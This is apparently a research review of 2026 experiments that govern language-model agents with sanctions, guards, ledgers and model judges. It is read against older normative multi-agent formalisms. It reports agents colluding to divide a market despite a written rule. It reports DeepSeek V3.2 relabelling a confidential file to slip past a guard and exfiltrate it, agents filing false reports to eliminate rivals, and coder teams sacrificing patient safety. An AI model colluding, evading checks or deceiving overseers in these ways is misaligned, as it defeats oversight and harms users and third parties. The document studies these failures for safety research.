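| Governance graph | Closest counterpart | Where the match fails |
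|---|---|---|
| Quantities, prices, market shares | Brute facts | |
| The Oracle's tests | Counts-as rules | Some tests cover several rounds, but a 2008 rule sees only one state |
| A firm's state, such as Warning | Institutional fact | It lasts until a transition ends it, whereas the 2008 organization recomputes its institutional facts after every action |
| The transition to Fined | Sanction rule | The fine depends on the firm's record as well as the present violation |
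| Suspension | Regimentation | It stops all production afterwards, not the act that broke the rule |
| Credits | Rewards in NPL(s) | The 2008 language has no constructs for rewards |
| Manifest | The organization's program | The manifest is public, and each log entry carries a digital fingerprint of it |

The match is weakest for regimentation. *Changing the Rules of the Game* (2025) models a regimented norm as a forbidden transition that leads back to the state where it began. The governance graph never blocks a firm's output in this way. The Controller refuses transitions that the manifest doesn't list, but this restricts the organization, not the firms. Blocking market division would also be awkward under the 2008 rule, which applies to one agent's action at a time. The firms choose their quantities simultaneously, and only the combination of their choices divides the market, so the organization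 would have to decide which firm's choice to refuse.

The log and the manifest together let an outsider check whether each recorded sanction follows from the published rules, but not whether the log is complete. 2OPL did not make this check possible.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues place their design in the normative multi-agent tradition. They cite AMELI and the 2013 work on monitors by Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, but not 2APL or 2OPL.

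### What the sanctions achieved

The study measures market division in two ways. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of a product is the sum of the firms' squared market shares, so it is 0.5 if two firms share the market equally and 1 if one has it all. The coefficient of variation (CV) shows how unevenly a firm spreads its output over the two products. Both measures are scored by how far they exceed their values in competitive equilibrium. With the costs above, the equilibrium HHI is about 0.54, so the HHI under complete division is 86% higher. An excess over 80% falls in tier 4, the most severe on a scale from 0 to 4.

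| | No rules | Constitution | Organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean HHI excess | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The organization reduced the mean tier in all six pairings. The constitution had no reliable effect, and GPT-5 Mini playing against itself colluded more under the constitution than without it (3.60 against 2.93). *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports a similar result from a pricing game, in which DeepSeek-R1 agents kept colluding after being told not to.

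The threat of sanctions was not enough by itself. The organization intervened in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. In the example above, dividing the market gains a firm about 356 a round, and the lowest fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, so the study's deterrence condition holds if the organization imposes the fine in three rounds out of five. Making the fine a share of profits also looks sensible given a model by the economist Joseph Harrington. As *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains, fixed fines alone don't change the price a cartel settles on in that model, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. The top rate of 100% is more doubtful, because a firm that loses its whole profit earns nothing that round whether it competes or colludes, so its only reason to change is to get the fine lifted.

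It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the fines. The notices in the third condition also gave the firms direct advice on how to score better ("diversify across commodities"), and no condition in the main comparison sent the notices without the fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues chose the fines and credits through several stages of trial runs in this market, but describe no similar search for a better constitution.

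The constitution was also harder to follow than it seems. It prohibited specialization that creates monopolies and told each firm to maximize its own profit. But some specialization is competitive, as the 47 and 27 units above show, and the constitution gave firms no way to tell how much was too much. Firms in the third condition, by contrast, learned every round whether they had specialized too much.

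A bigger problem is that the study measures success by the same kind of market structure that the organization punishes. Suppose each firm in the example makes 30 units of both products. The firms then share the market equally, so the run falls in tier 0, "no evidence". But the price is 70, the same as under market division, and each firm earns 1,500, still more than in competition. One of the Oracle's tests checks whether firms keep producing similar amounts, so the organization might detect this, but the tier would not change. The fall in profits suggests that this was not the usual outcome, though fines may account for some of the fall. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) goes further and defines collusion by how firms would react if one of them undercut the others, which can't be inferred from market shares.

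Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms could learn to game fixed thresholds, and that markets with more firms or open communication need separate tests. Their organization was present from the first round, and *Sticky Collusion* (2026) points out that interventions like this one act on collusion as it forms, so the result doesn't show that the same fines would break up an established cartel.

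### Obeying a rule and being stopped from breaking it

A different experiment found that a written rule worked perfectly. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports the first study from the POLIS research programme, which covered 5,280 episodes. In the main part, a language model plans a task that involves a company's confidential file. It can give the file to a specialist inside the company or to a better one outside, but the file may leave the company only after approval or an authorized removal of sensitive content. Using the outside specialist earns 10 points without approval and 9 with it. Using the inside specialist earns between 2 and 10 points, so the incentive to send the file outside varies.

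The study separates attempted from realized violations. An attempt is a prohibited action that the model selects, and it becomes a realized violation only if the system carries it out. A fixed program, not another model, decides which is which. Each of six arrangements ran for 384 episodes:

| Arrangement | Realized violations | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 332 |
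| Short rule in the prompt | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed constitution in the prompt | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed rule plus the file's original permission | 7 | 359 |
| Guard that checks the file's current label | 22 | 358 |
| Guard that checks the original restriction | 0 | 367 |

The two zeros have different causes. The models never attempted a violation under the constitution, but with the second guard they attempted violations in 51 episodes, and the guard blocked them all. An operator who looked only at realized violations would not know that the second system depends entirely on its guard. *SOCpilot* (2026) describes the same pattern in responses to computer security incidents, where models from different providers broke an identical written policy at different rates until a fixed check brought violations close to zero.

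Both guards are forms of regimentation, and the notation of the 2008 language shows why one failed. For a file F, they amount to:

```
{outside(F), marked_private(F)} ⇒ {viol_⊥}
{outside(F), -authorized(F)} ⇒ {viol_⊥}
```

The planner could make the first condition false by relabelling or reformatting the file. DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 18 of 24 chances, then sent the file out. Nobody had told it to look for a loophole, but its prompt explained what the guard checked. The second guard relies on a fact that only an approval or an authorized removal can change. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, also found that a check needs the right facts. Their enforcement program judged actions with 93.0% accuracy using the state of the simulated company, compared with 68.8% for a filter that checked only the content.

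A blocked planner in POLIS keeps control and can choose again. In 44 of the 51 blocked episodes, it then finished the task legally. This is a clear improvement on the 2008 transition rule, which gives a blocked agent no information.

The constitution succeeded here but failed in the Cournot market, probably because the tasks differ. The POLIS rule forbids one recognizable act and specifies a legal alternative that loses only one point. Market division develops over many rounds through individually permissible choices. The evidence is also limited, despite the number of episodes. Only the planner is a language model in the main study, the researcher deliberately built the relabelling loophole, and zero violations in 384 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

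A smaller POLIS experiment shows that publishing a rule can have side effects. Four agents shared 100 units of computing power, and the system capped each request at 30. When the agents could see the cap, those that needed less than 30 units were more likely to request exactly 30. Among agents told to maximise everyone's welfare, such requests rose from 2 to 16 out of 256 decisions. Adding a sentence that told them to request only what they needed reduced the number to zero.

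Abdullah X cites earlier work on normative multi-agent systems and electronic institutions, including d'Inverno and colleagues, as the source of the general approach.

### The same organization with worse agents

If an organization's guarantees don't depend on the agents' internals, they should still hold when those internals are damaged. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) tested this in a simulated mining settlement, where a central ledger accepts or refuses every action by comparing it with the state of the world. The experiments checked five properties: there is one accepted history, the ledger refuses every invalid action with a reason, duties can be recovered from the record, no work counts twice, and the ledger never accepts a false claim that a duty is complete.

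The original agents were conventional programs with stores of beliefs, closer to 2APL agents than to language models. When Marsden and colleagues removed the filter that decided which observations became beliefs, the average number of beliefs rose from 817 to about 44,000, and accepted actions fell from about 17 to 6 per run. They also shut agents down mid-task, and later replaced all the agents with a language model that kept no memory between sessions. After a restart, the new agents learned their duties from the ledger, and no work was counted twice.

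In another test, the agents received a report of a batch of goods that didn't exist. Agents set to trust the source made about 900 attempts per run to act on the report, while those set to distrust it made none. The ledger refused all 5,455 attempts, which kept the error out of the record, but the agents that trusted the source still wasted their week.

All five properties held throughout, though the test of the last one was weak. All 2,581 of the language model's reports of completed duties were correct, so the ledger never had a false claim to reject. Marsden and colleagues also note that no agent had a reason to look for a way around the organization. The experiment did not test behaviour like DeepSeek's relabelling in POLIS.

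The language model coped better with refusals. The original agents retried about 41 times per run when another agent had reserved something they needed, because their programs did not use the refusal. The language model tried between one and three times, but three runs are too few to establish that it stopped because it had read the reason for the refusal.

Marsden and colleagues then kept the original agents fixed and damaged the organization instead. A tribunal in the settlement decides whether a mine collapse was sabotage. One rule requires it to examine the site more closely if a warning sign appeared suddenly. Without this rule, the tribunal blamed the wrong cause or person in 44 of 107 sabotage cases; with it, the tribunal did so in 4. It reached the same number of verdicts either way, so counting verdicts would not have revealed the problem. The assumption that the organization is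 reliable therefore needs its own tests. Marsden and colleagues found the literature on electronic institutions only after finishing their experiments, so they arrived independently at a design much like AMELI's.

### Making one agent responsible

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied agents that cooperate on one project. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program should catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most 1,000 dollars per patient on average, but no program can do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so the program must treat at least 27. Each treatment costs 4,000 dollars and each discharge costs 500, so the average is at least 1,445 dollars.

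The researchers compared a single agent with a team of a manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model from Anthropic. Teams usually sacrificed more safety than the single agent. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested, at 3 points.

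Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Coders kept to their own modules, so teams were less likely to test the whole program, discover the harm and try to fix it. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap.

A group chat helped some models and not others, and having agents review one another's work was unreliable. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not close the gap either. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a safety specification, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The specification alone helped modestly and unevenly, apparently by making the coders more cautious, since it didn't make them test more.

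The 2013 version of 2OPL names one agent as the subject of each obligation so that the organization can notify that agent, but the sepsis task suggests that naming someone also affects whether anyone acts. The safety lead is still not a form of external enforcement, because the role exists only in prompts and no program detects whether the lead does nothing. An organization could require the lead to test the complete program before release, because testing is observable, but judging whether a repair was adequate would be harder.

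Srinivasan and colleagues trace the idea of diffusion of responsibility to social psychology and studies of organizational disasters, not to the older work on agent roles. They tested only Claude models, and another Claude model identified the three behaviours in the transcripts.

### When a model has to judge the violation

The Cournot firms submit numbers and the POLIS planner chooses from a fixed list of actions, so a program can check their behaviour as it would check a 2APL agent's external action. But much of what language models produce is free text, and no simple condition on facts can decide whether an advertisement is deceptive. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) uses a language model to judge violations by agents that compete to market products, answer users or catch fish. This judge agreed with a more expensive model on 81 to 89% of agents.

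Agreement with people can be much worse. *PROBE* (2026), a study of policy compliance, compared a model judge with two human annotators on 207 cases. The judge found a violation in 159 cases, and the humans disagreed with 121 of these findings. If an organization had applied sanctions automatically, as 2OPL does, it would have punished about three innocent agents for every guilty one. An auditing model can also learn to exploit the judge. While one was being trained to provoke violations, the judge's reports of one type of violation rose from 133 to 302, but a fixed check confirmed none of them.

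Ye and Steinhardt also let agents report each other. In their simplest system, any report removed the accused agent, which then earned nothing more. Half of the agents were badly behaved, and some filed false reports to eliminate competitors. In two of the three settings, the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. A better version scored each agent's reliability over time and increased the penalty for repeated false reports. It removed half as many good agents while removing the same share of bad ones. Grossi and colleagues wanted a tribunal for this problem, but Ye and Steinhardt reached it through economics and research on human punishment, without drawing on normative multi-agent systems.

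Removal works through the environment, whatever the agent thinks of it. A fine in the Cournot study reduces a number that the model sees in its next prompt. No one loses real money, so the fine matters only because the model treats that number as something to maximise. Language models have an advantage over N-2APL agents in that they can respond to an unfamiliar penalty as soon as a notice describes it, whereas N-2APL agents can't weigh a kind of sanction that their programmer never ranked.

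A language model has no list of priorities to inspect, so an operator can learn how it weighs a fine only by watching what it does. The wording of a task can also affect whether a model violates a restriction. In POLIS, without any rule, three equivalent descriptions of the same task led to the same result on violations only 63.5% of the time. The guard that checked the original restriction raised this to 100%, because it blocked the prohibited action however the model had interpreted the task.
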